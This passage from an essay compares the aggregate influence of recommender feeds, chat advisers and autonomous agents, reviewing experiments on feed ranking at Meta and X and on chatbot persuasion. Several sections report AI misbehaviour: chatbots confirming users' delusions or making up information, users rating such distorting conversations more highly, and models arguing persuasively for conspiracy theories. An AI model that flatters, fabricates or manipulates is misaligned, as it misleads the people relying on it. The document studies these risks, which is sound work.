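The direction of the changes matters because they can cancel out. Suppose the feed also shows repair videos, so that of the 50,000 changed decisions, 30,000 are to buy a new laptop and 20,000 are to keep an old one. Laptop makers gain only 10,000 sales. The total of 50,000 is more useful for judging whether people make up their own minds, while the net gain of 10,000 is more useful for judging the effect on a market or an election. When thousands of shop assistants give bad advice, their mistakes partly offset one another, whereas one chat adviser with 50 million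 users can make the same mistake with all of them.

Effects can also differ between groups who see the same thing. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. With repetition, people who viewed scientific authority favourably found the messages easier to understand and became more likely to support climate action, while those who viewed it unfavourably found them more tiring and became less likely to support it. The average effect across both groups could be close to zero even though many people had changed their views.

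Frequency is the hardest component to measure. The calculation for the laptop videos assumes that the fifth showing has as much effect as the first. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang found that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can shift voters' opinions further and further, but they used simulated versions of Google search, X and Alexa, with 1,488 undecided voters in total. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) studied partisan media and found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also concluded that detecting the cumulative effect of several doses in an experiment would require an unrealistic number of participants. Estimates of a feed's effect over a year therefore rest on an assumption about repeated exposure that experimenters can rarely check.

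### Why reach often matters most

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* mainly argues that messages vary far more in reach than in their effect on each person who sees them. The essay criticises research on political advertising, misinformation and AI-generated propaganda for concentrating on persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message with a huge audience therefore usually has more impact than a highly persuasive message with an ordinary audience.

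For example, a typical post might reach 1,000 people and change the minds of 10. A post that is three times as persuasive would change 30 minds. A post that is no more persuasive than usual but reaches 100 times as many people would change 1,000.

Research on chatbots fits this pattern. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. According to their co-author Rand (2025), extra training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Even if the two gains multiplied, a model would be less than twice as persuasive, while a feed can easily change the size of a post's audience by a larger factor.

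The essay is about pieces of content rather than AI systems. But its conclusion is especially relevant to recommender systems, because they determine how many people see each piece and so can have a large influence without generating any text.

A large audience can come with a smaller effect on each person. In *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, Tucker (2012) used experiments that showed some people a video ad for a product and others an unrelated placebo ad. The ads with more views did less to increase people's intention to buy. Multiplying an effect measured in a small test by the audience of a popular feed can therefore overstate the total effect. But the total still grows with the audience unless the effect per person shrinks by at least the same factor. An ad with ten times the views and a third of the effect per person has more than three times the total effect.

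Reach can also be hard to get. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, note that people have to receive a message before they can accept it, and that most studies of AI persuasion skip the first step by paying participants for their attention. They estimated that persuading a voter by chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74, compared with $100 by traditional methods, but that campaigns could expand the traditional methods much more easily. A company whose chatbot people already use every day doesn't have to find people willing to talk to it, as a campaign does, so its reach on a political question depends mostly on how many of its users ask about politics.

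### An adviser and an agent

A system with a low autonomy level might influence more decisions in total than one with a high level. In an invented example, a chat adviser helps 50 million people with one decision each, such as whether to replace a laptop, and changes one decision in 100, for a total of 500,000. Over the same period, an agent makes ten purchases for each of its 20,000 users without asking them first, for a total of 200,000 decisions. The adviser's total is two and a half times the agent's, even though the adviser's users make every final decision themselves.

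Which system affects more decisions depends entirely on the numbers. With 100,000 users, the agent makes a million decisions, twice as many as the adviser changes. With 50,000 users, the two are equal. The example supports the claim that a low-level system can have more influence than a high-level one, but it gives no reason to think it usually does.

These totals also overstate the agent's influence, because an agent can make a decision for someone without changing the outcome. If the woman with the ageing laptop would have picked the same replacement herself, the agent saved her an hour but didn't affect what she owns. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate likewise made some decisions that an informed superior would have made the same way. If the shopping agent changes a fifth of the purchases it makes, it needs 250,000 users to match the adviser.

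| System | Users | Decisions per user | Share changed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 50 million | 1 | 1% | 500,000 |
| Agent | 20,000 | 10 | 100% | 200,000 |
| Agent with more users | 100,000 | 10 | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| Agent whose users often agree with it | 100,000 | 10 | 20% | 200,000 |

The adviser's one in 100 is the share of users who decide differently because of the advice, which is usually smaller than the share who follow it.

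A low rate can still produce a large number of cases when a chatbot is widely used. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations between consumers and its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It found that 0.076 percent, or about one in 1,300, could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this potential. Sharma and colleagues call 100 million conservative, since ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users.

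The classifier looked for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, so not all of those 76,000 conversations changed someone's mind. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief were rarer, appearing in 0.048 percent of conversations. That figure is probably too low as a count of distorted beliefs, because people who act on bad advice may never return to the chat to say so. It may also be too high as a measure of influence, because the study had no comparison group. Claude most often contributed to a distortion by agreeing with something the user already believed, and some of those users would have kept believing it without a chatbot.

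The rates also varied by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. Software development made up about 40 percent of all use, so counting everyone who uses a chatbot overstates its reach on personal questions.

### The scales do not claim to measure influence

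Feng and colleagues could fairly object that they never set out to measure influence. They keep an agent's level separate from its environment, and the size of its audience is part of that environment. Morris and colleagues could add that they listed targeted manipulation among the risks of Level 2. Lassiter and Bent repeat this warning in their survey of AI agents and apply it to recommender systems, targeted advertisements and content moderation algorithms.

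The argument is about how people use autonomy scales, so it holds even though the objection is right that the scales don't measure influence. If a regulator has ten inspectors and sends them to the ten AI systems with the highest autonomy levels, none will inspect a Level 2 feed, even though the people who rated it Level 2 warned about radicalization.

### One action can outweigh many small ones

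Counting changed decisions gives each one the same weight. If a fifth of the adviser's 500,000 changed decisions are mistakes that cost $50 each, the total loss is $5 million. An agent that deletes a company's only customer database could do more damage than that in a few seconds. According to *Separating Capability from Permission*, actions become harder to reverse and failures harder to contain as autonomy increases. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that AI systems can now carry out serious attacks by themselves, at least in tests with their safeguards switched off.

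Part of the answer is to weight each changed decision by the harm it does and by how hard it is to reverse. This doesn't always give the agent more weight than the adviser. If an adviser with 50 million users wrongly tells one in a million of them that two medicines are safe to take together, 50 people receive advice that could kill them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, includes the case of a well-meaning user who follows a wrong recommendation. It also notes that a model that only produces text can act directly in fewer ways than one connected to tools, but may still have substantial influence if people or software act on its outputs.

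Many small changes can also add up to a large, irreversible result. If a candidate would otherwise lose an election by 5,000 votes, a feed that leads 6,000 nonvoters to vote for that candidate changes who governs, even though each of those votes has little effect by itself.

Even so, the objection shows that reach cannot replace autonomy in deciding how closely to scrutinize a system. A person who reads bad advice has a chance to notice the mistake before acting on it, while an autonomous attack on a hospital's computers may be over before anyone looks. Such an attack could be devastating even if the agent had only one user. For harms of this kind, what an agent can do without approval is much more informative than how many people use it.

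### Agents can persuade people too

Agents that act can also persuade, so they are not fully distinct from advisers. An agent that buys a laptop may explain its choice, and its user may remember the explanation the next time she shops. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) warns that agents can sway people's judgment simply by talking to them. It cites a study of 320 people playing trust games who trusted suggestions from language models nearly five times as much as suggestions from humans.

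Agents may also come to reach as many people as chatbots do, especially since companies offer both in the same products. If the shopping agent had 50 million users and made ten purchases for each, it would make 500 million decisions. Even if it changed only one in 100, it would change 5 million decisions, ten times the adviser's total. Ranking the two systems by autonomy level would then correctly rank them by aggregate influence.

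The argument survives this objection, because it requires only that some low-level systems have a large aggregate influence. Feeds would still be among the most influential systems, even if popular agents were too. But the objection will become more important as agents spread. If most people get their advice from products that can also act, a regulator who inspects those products for their autonomy will already be inspecting the most influential advisers, and feeds may be the only systems that require a separate reason for inspection.

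The user-role scale is not designed to detect an agent's influence on people other than its user. If a campaign worker approved every post an agent wrote, the agent would be at a fairly low autonomy level, however many people read the posts.

### Newspapers and search engines had mass influence first

A popular printed newspaper has no formal autonomy but can reach millions of people every morning. If influence on that scale is a reason to scrutinise a feed, it seems to be a reason to scrutinise newspapers too, so the argument may have little to do with AI.

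The best response to this objection is to accept most of it. The argument depends on how much influence a system has, not on whether that kind of influence is new, and many countries have long regulated who may own newspapers and broadcasters. Search engines support the argument more than they weaken it. Morris and colleagues put them at Level 1, the lowest level that involves any AI, yet the order of search results can affect which sources millions of people read.

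AI systems are also harder to check than newspapers. Everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same front page, so a rival or a reader can point out a mistake or a slant. Fifty million users of a chat adviser may each get a different answer, and perhaps only the company can see whether the answers lean one way. A chat adviser can also respond to a user's doubts, which a newspaper can't do.

If people who gave up a feed would turn to a newspaper with the same slant, the feed's influence is much smaller when measured against the newspaper than when measured against reading nothing. Someone who claims that AI has added to the influence of older media therefore needs evidence that compares feeds with newspapers.

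### Whether the influence belongs to the operator

It may seem odd to rank AI systems by influence, because the influence belongs to their operators. A feed, for example, has no political opinions, and people at a company choose the rule that ranks its posts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who imagines people delegating more and more decisions to tools from the top two AI companies, which would increase "the de facto influence of the corporate owners". Performative power, one proposed measure of influence, also focuses on the operator and the changes it could cause by altering its system.

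An influence is just as large whoever is responsible for it, so an inspector who wants to find out how a company affects its users still has to study the feed. But the objection changes what she should count. If one company runs three apps with 20 million users each and ranks posts in all of them by the same rule, each app looks less important than an adviser with 50 million users, but the company reaches up to 60 million people. Similarly, if a vendor supplies the same model to 500 shops with 100,000 customers each, no shop's chatbot looks important, but the model could be advising 50 million people. A list of individual products would miss this combined reach, whether the inspector sorted it by autonomy or by audience.

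A system may also influence people in ways its operator does not want. Anthropic presumably did not want Claude to confirm people's delusions. But Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a higher share of positive ratings to conversations with at least moderate potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Companies often train chatbots on human feedback, which can make a model more inclined to agree with people. An inspector who checked only what the company intended would miss this problem.

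## What experiments on social media feeds show

A feed can influence people only through its choice and order of posts. Researchers have tested how much this matters by changing some users' feeds and leaving others' unchanged. The results depend heavily on what kind of feed people had before and what kind replaced it.

### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system first gathers candidate posts, including those from friends, groups and followed accounts, and often some from strangers. Facebook (2021) reported an average of more than 1,000 candidate posts per user per day, for over 2 billion users. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a lightweight model cuts the list to about 500. Other models then predict how the user will respond to each post, for instance how likely she is to like it or reply to it. A typical system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight, adds the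 results to get the post's score, and puts the highest-scoring posts first.

Twitter, now called X, published its weights in March 2023. No major platform had done this before, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A like counted for half as much as a retweet, which passes a post on to one's own followers. A reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*

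Suppose the woman with the ageing laptop opens a feed with these weights and finds three posts: a friend's photo of a laptop he has repaired, a news article about laptop prices, and a stranger's claim that only fools repair laptops. A post's score is the sum of each chance, in percent, times its weight. For the photo, that is 0.5 × 20 + 1 × 2 + 27 × 1 = 39.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 27 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
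|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 39 | 13 |
| News article | 6% | 6% | 2% | 63 | 11 |
| Stranger's claim | 4% | 2% | 5% | 139 | 9 |

With Twitter's weights, the stranger's claim ranks first and the friend's photo last. If an engineer lowers the weight of a reply to 1, the order reverses, even though the posts and the woman haven't changed. Platforms change such weights often, so Twitter stored them separately from the rest of its code.

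Knowing a feed's scoring formula isn't enough to tell how the feed affects people. Twitter, for example, multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned that the posts' audience could have grown by more or less than that, because users' responses affect what the software shows next. To measure a feed's effects, researchers have mostly compared feeds ranked by score with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first.

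### The Meta experiments of 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several feed experiments with 17 outside academics. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence (quoted in Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

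In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting adults to either the standard ranked feed or a chronological one for three months. They recruited participants through invitations at the top of users' feeds, so heavy users were more likely to take part. Participants with the standard feed spent 73 percent more time on the platforms each day than the average US user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more than the average user, or about a fifth less time than the standard-feed group. Iyer reports that people in the chronological group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

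The chronological feed also changed what people saw. On Facebook, it increased political content, normally 13.5 percent of participants' feeds, by 15 percent. Content from untrustworthy sources, normally 2.6 percent, rose by 69 percent, while uncivil posts, normally 3.2 percent, fell by 43 percent. Sources that shared the user's politics supplied 48.1 percent of the chronological feed, compared with 53.7 percent of the standard one. The share from sources with opposing politics also fell, while the share from politically moderate or mixed sources rose.

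Even so, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in issue polarization (how far apart people's positions are), affective polarization (how much people dislike the opposing party), political knowledge or other key attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes and beliefs. A third experiment removed reshared posts, which more than halved the share of political news in people's feeds. Participants then knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

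These studies were large and their estimates precise, so they are evidence against the idea that a few months of a different feed will greatly change an average Facebook user's politics. They are weaker evidence about the effects of the years people had already spent using the ranked feed. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, suggested that the studies may have found little change because three months was too short, the platforms had been around for too long, or people had too many other sources of information. Participants with a chronological feed also still saw posts from friends whose own feeds the algorithm had ranked.

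### Switching the algorithm on at X

An experiment on X tested switching feeds in both directions. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited US users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. X took no part in the study. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment, and the rest the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups, two that switched feeds and two that stayed on the feed they had used before.

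| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Prioritise issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Have a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
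| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of switching the algorithm on. People who switched it on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) is 0.7 to 8.7 points. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, positively (1.8 to 13.0).

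The direction of these effects is clearer than their size, since some of the intervals reach down to less than one point. Because testing many outcomes raises the risk that one will look significant by luck, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55 percent of it.

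Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The last two columns of the table differ by a point or less in every row, and the combined index moved by only 0.02 standard deviations, again in the conservative direction. A small sample can't explain the difference, because three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment and its estimates were precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations.

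Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. The estimated effects on a measure combining the two were at most 0.004 standard deviations. The changes in opinion seem to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats barely changing theirs, though the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

### Why switching off might not undo switching on

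Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm introduces people to accounts that they follow and keep following. For example, a user who switches to the algorithmic feed might see posts from an activist she had never heard of and follow him. If she later switches back to the chronological feed, it will show her everything he posts, because it shows posts from the accounts she follows.

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their chronological and algorithmic feeds. Political activists wrote 22 percent of the posts in the chronological feeds and 27 percent in the algorithmic ones, while the share from news organisations fell from 27 percent to 11 percent. The algorithm boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched the algorithm on became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account (confidence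 interval 0.5 to 7.0), while people who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

The researchers also examined what the chronological feed would have shown people at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not. There was no such difference before the experiment. Seven weeks with the algorithm had therefore changed people's chronological feeds, which the algorithm was not supposed to affect.

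This could explain the Meta results. If years of ranked feeds had already shaped whom people followed, and perhaps what they thought, seeing posts from the same accounts in a different order for three months might change little. Finding no effect from turning ranking off would then not rule out a substantial effect from turning it on.

The table offers some further support, because after seven weeks the people who had switched the algorithm on answered much like people who had used it all along. But people had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Long-term users of the algorithm were also only slightly more likely to follow a conservative account than people who had stayed on the chronological feed, a smaller gap than the proposed mechanism would imply.

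X's algorithm could have made users more conservative without the company intending it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the algorithm promoted whatever engaged people, which in that setting happened to lean conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed.

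### Other reasons the results might differ

Switching users between a ranked and a chronological feed is a different treatment on X than on Facebook. Facebook's ranked feed contained less politics than its chronological feed, while X's contained more. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, compared with 13.5 percent on Facebook and 5.3 percent on Instagram in the Meta experiments, though the two teams may have defined "political" differently.

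The experiments also took place at different times. In autumn 2020, Americans were hearing about the election from many sources, and many had already made up their minds. In summer 2023, the war in Ukraine and the Trump investigations were still developing, so opinions on them may have been easier to change. The X results may no longer describe the platform, because it now ranks posts with a model adapted from the chatbot Grok (X, 2026).

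Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Both teams measured affective polarization, and neither found an effect. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on policy priorities and views of current events, which are probably less fixed than feelings about a political party.

However, platform, timing and choice of questions were the same for everyone on X, so they cannot explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect there and switching it off did not. Differences between the users might explain it. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to make them alike in these respects and got similar results, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. People who deliberately avoid an algorithm might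 react to it more strongly than people who never thought about it.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by switching the algorithm on for a random half of users with chronological feeds, then later switching it off. If their new opinions lasted, personality could not be the whole explanation. Nobody in the X experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off, so the claim that the effects on opinion persist is still an inference from the accounts people followed.

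### Changing feeds without the platform's help

Ranked and chronological feeds differ in many ways, and the effects of some differences may cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, had fewer uncivil posts but more from untrustworthy sources. Researchers can now change one kind of content at a time with a browser extension that reorders a feed before the user sees it.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how much hostile political content people saw on X in a ten-day experiment, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes,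 a browser extension moved flagged posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

The 1,256 participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group (0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Just one week of reordering therefore changed affective polarization, while three months of a chronological feed had not detectably changed it on Facebook. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them probably guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The extra anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues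 did not test how long the change in warmth lasted.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and larger test. They assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative promoted compassionate and thoughtful posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

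Across all five alternatives, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Each alternative seemed to reduce polarization, but only the two described above did so significantly on their own, by 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. Seven of the ten main outcomes did not change significantly, including news knowledge, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X, so a less divisive feed need not always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

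An effect of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 51st percentile. Stray and colleagues describe the 1.5 degrees as equivalent to reversing two and a half years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization, which is about 0.6 degrees a year. This comparison makes a small effect sound large because the attitude normally changes slowly. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but people use social media mostly on their phones, so the same change across all devices might have had a larger effect.

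Both experiments show what a platform could do by changing its ranking, whereas the X experiment shows what a platform's own algorithm has done.

### What studies of individuals leave out

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users while the rest of society stayed the same. If a platform changed everyone's feed, the people who write posts would probably change too. Suppose politicians notice that angry posts rank well and become angrier everywhere, including on television. Users of both the algorithmic and the chronological feed would hear them. If hostility rose by five degrees in both groups, there would be no difference between them, and the experiment would not detect the increase.

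Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, make this point about the Facebook and Instagram experiment. Stray and colleagues say their own design has the same limit. They expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects than they measured, because less polarized users share less polarizing posts and creators would have a reason to write more constructively. That is plausible but untested, and creators might also learn to write posts that the software rates as constructive but readers find just as divisive.

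A country's political audiences can become more or less separate even if nobody's survey answers change. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) studied this in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, using a simulation fitted to Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. It modelled which of politicians' and news outlets' posts users saw and which they retweeted. When the researchers gave every simulated user a chronological feed, attention spread across more sources and audiences overlapped more in every month studied. Simulated prompts to think about accuracy left the separation between audiences essentially unchanged.

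The simulation tracked real changes in separation only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61. It also kept the politicians' and outlets' posts fixed, so it could not show whether politicians and outlets would write differently for a different feed. And it assumed that users never retweet a source they had not retweeted the month before, which leaves out the discovery of new accounts that Gauthier and colleagues consider important.

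Multiplying the experimental effects by a platform's whole audience would also be a mistake. Gauthier and colleagues measured the algorithm's effect on rejection of the Trump investigations only in regular X users who had chosen the chronological feed, and most of the people they recruited already had the algorithm on. About 21 percent of US adults, or roughly 54 million people, say they use X, according to a Pew Research Center estimate that Science Media Centre Spain cites. Taking 5.5 percent of them gives 3 million, but the experiment doesn't show that the algorithm made that many people reject the investigations.

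Stray and colleagues think their six-month study was long enough for people to adjust to the new feeds, since users usually take about three months to respond to a change in ranking. To measure slower effects, researchers would have to assign feeds to people before they first joined a platform, follow them for years and stop them from switching.

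## What experiments on chat advisers show

A chat adviser talks to one person about one subject, which makes it easier to test than a feed. Researchers usually pay people to discuss a topic with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, then compare their opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation. The effects are much larger than those in most experiments on feeds. But these experiments measure the effect of a conversation once it takes place, and in ordinary life people choose what to discuss with a chatbot.

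### Assigned conversations about politics

The tests of 19 language models by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, discussed earlier, are probably the largest set of these experiments. The 76,977 participants, all UK adults, rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a chatbot and rated the statement again. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The leading models of early 2025 moved opinion by about ten points compared with the control group. An average rating of 40 would become 50, for example, which does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

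Much of the effect didn't require a conversation. A single 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and talking to the same model added 3.6. The effects also faded, with between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate change remaining a month after people had talked to GPT-4o.

The most effective technique was instructing the model to supply information and evidence, which added 2.3 points to the effect of a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best strategy added 1.4 points. Giving the model details about the user added only 0.4 points. Model size mattered less than training. The researchers predicted that ten times more computing power would add 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

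One method the researchers tested resembles the way a social media feed ranks posts. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far each reply would change the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of two freely downloadable models from 7.3 points to about 9.6, but added only 0.6 points for commercial models. A company could do the same with a popular chat adviser without changing its autonomy level, since the adviser would still only answer questions.

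The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can argue for false claims. They had 3,996 Americans each talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model argued for or against the theory. Several leading models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

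A chatbot can change beliefs without being told to persuade. In one of the experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers removed the instruction to persuade and let the chatbot offer relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief in conspiracy theories still fell by 11.6 points, not detectably less than with the instruction. An ordinary chat adviser that answers a factual question might therefore have a similar effect, although nobody designed it to persuade.

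People may hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about individual policies. Two months before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change those views in an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of political advertisements. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that the conversations lasted about six minutes and that a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved Harris supporters more than two points towards him. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

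About a third of the change remained when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. Without facts and evidence, the chatbots were less than half as persuasive.

These points measure preference, and a committed Trump supporter can move 3.9 points towards Harris on the scale and still vote for Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that a chatbot wins four votes for each one that advertising wins.

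*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they too outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Advertisements are an easy standard for chatbots to beat, because they can't answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people, who can answer them, in four experiments that included 18,978 text conversations.

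The human persuaders included 132 ordinary participants, 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy positions that everyone would argue for, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI still won, so 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

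| Persuader | Change in opinion compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | 9.7 points |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 points |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of people. The AI's advantage held on all ten policy issues but was somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue.

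The fifth row of the table suggests that the AI's advantage comes from supplying more information in the time available, rather than from some psychological insight that people lack. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI sent 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. An advantage of this kind would make the AI less of a threat in spoken debate, or with people who skim long answers.

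In the last experiment, the AI and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm asked people to donate to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective at raising donations. The canvassers had to work by text, which may not have been their usual method, but people gave real money.

### Whether changed opinions lead to action

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the chatbot that changes opinions most also changes behaviour most. The study involved 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A participant counted as having signed only after opening a separate website, entering a name and email address, agreeing to receive updates and clicking the button.

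In the first experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people who had chatted about something neutral. They also gave more of a cash bonus to the organisation behind the petition, but only by about eight pence on average. In the second experiment, the difference in signing was 19.7 points.

The researchers then tested whether the chatbot versions that most increased support for a petition also produced the most signatures. They compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlations between changes in opinion and signing were close to zero, at 0.05 and 0.18. With so few versions to compare, the tests could have missed a moderate relationship.

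Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions in the second experiment but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies increased them the most, by 23.7 points, but even supplying facts led many people to sign.

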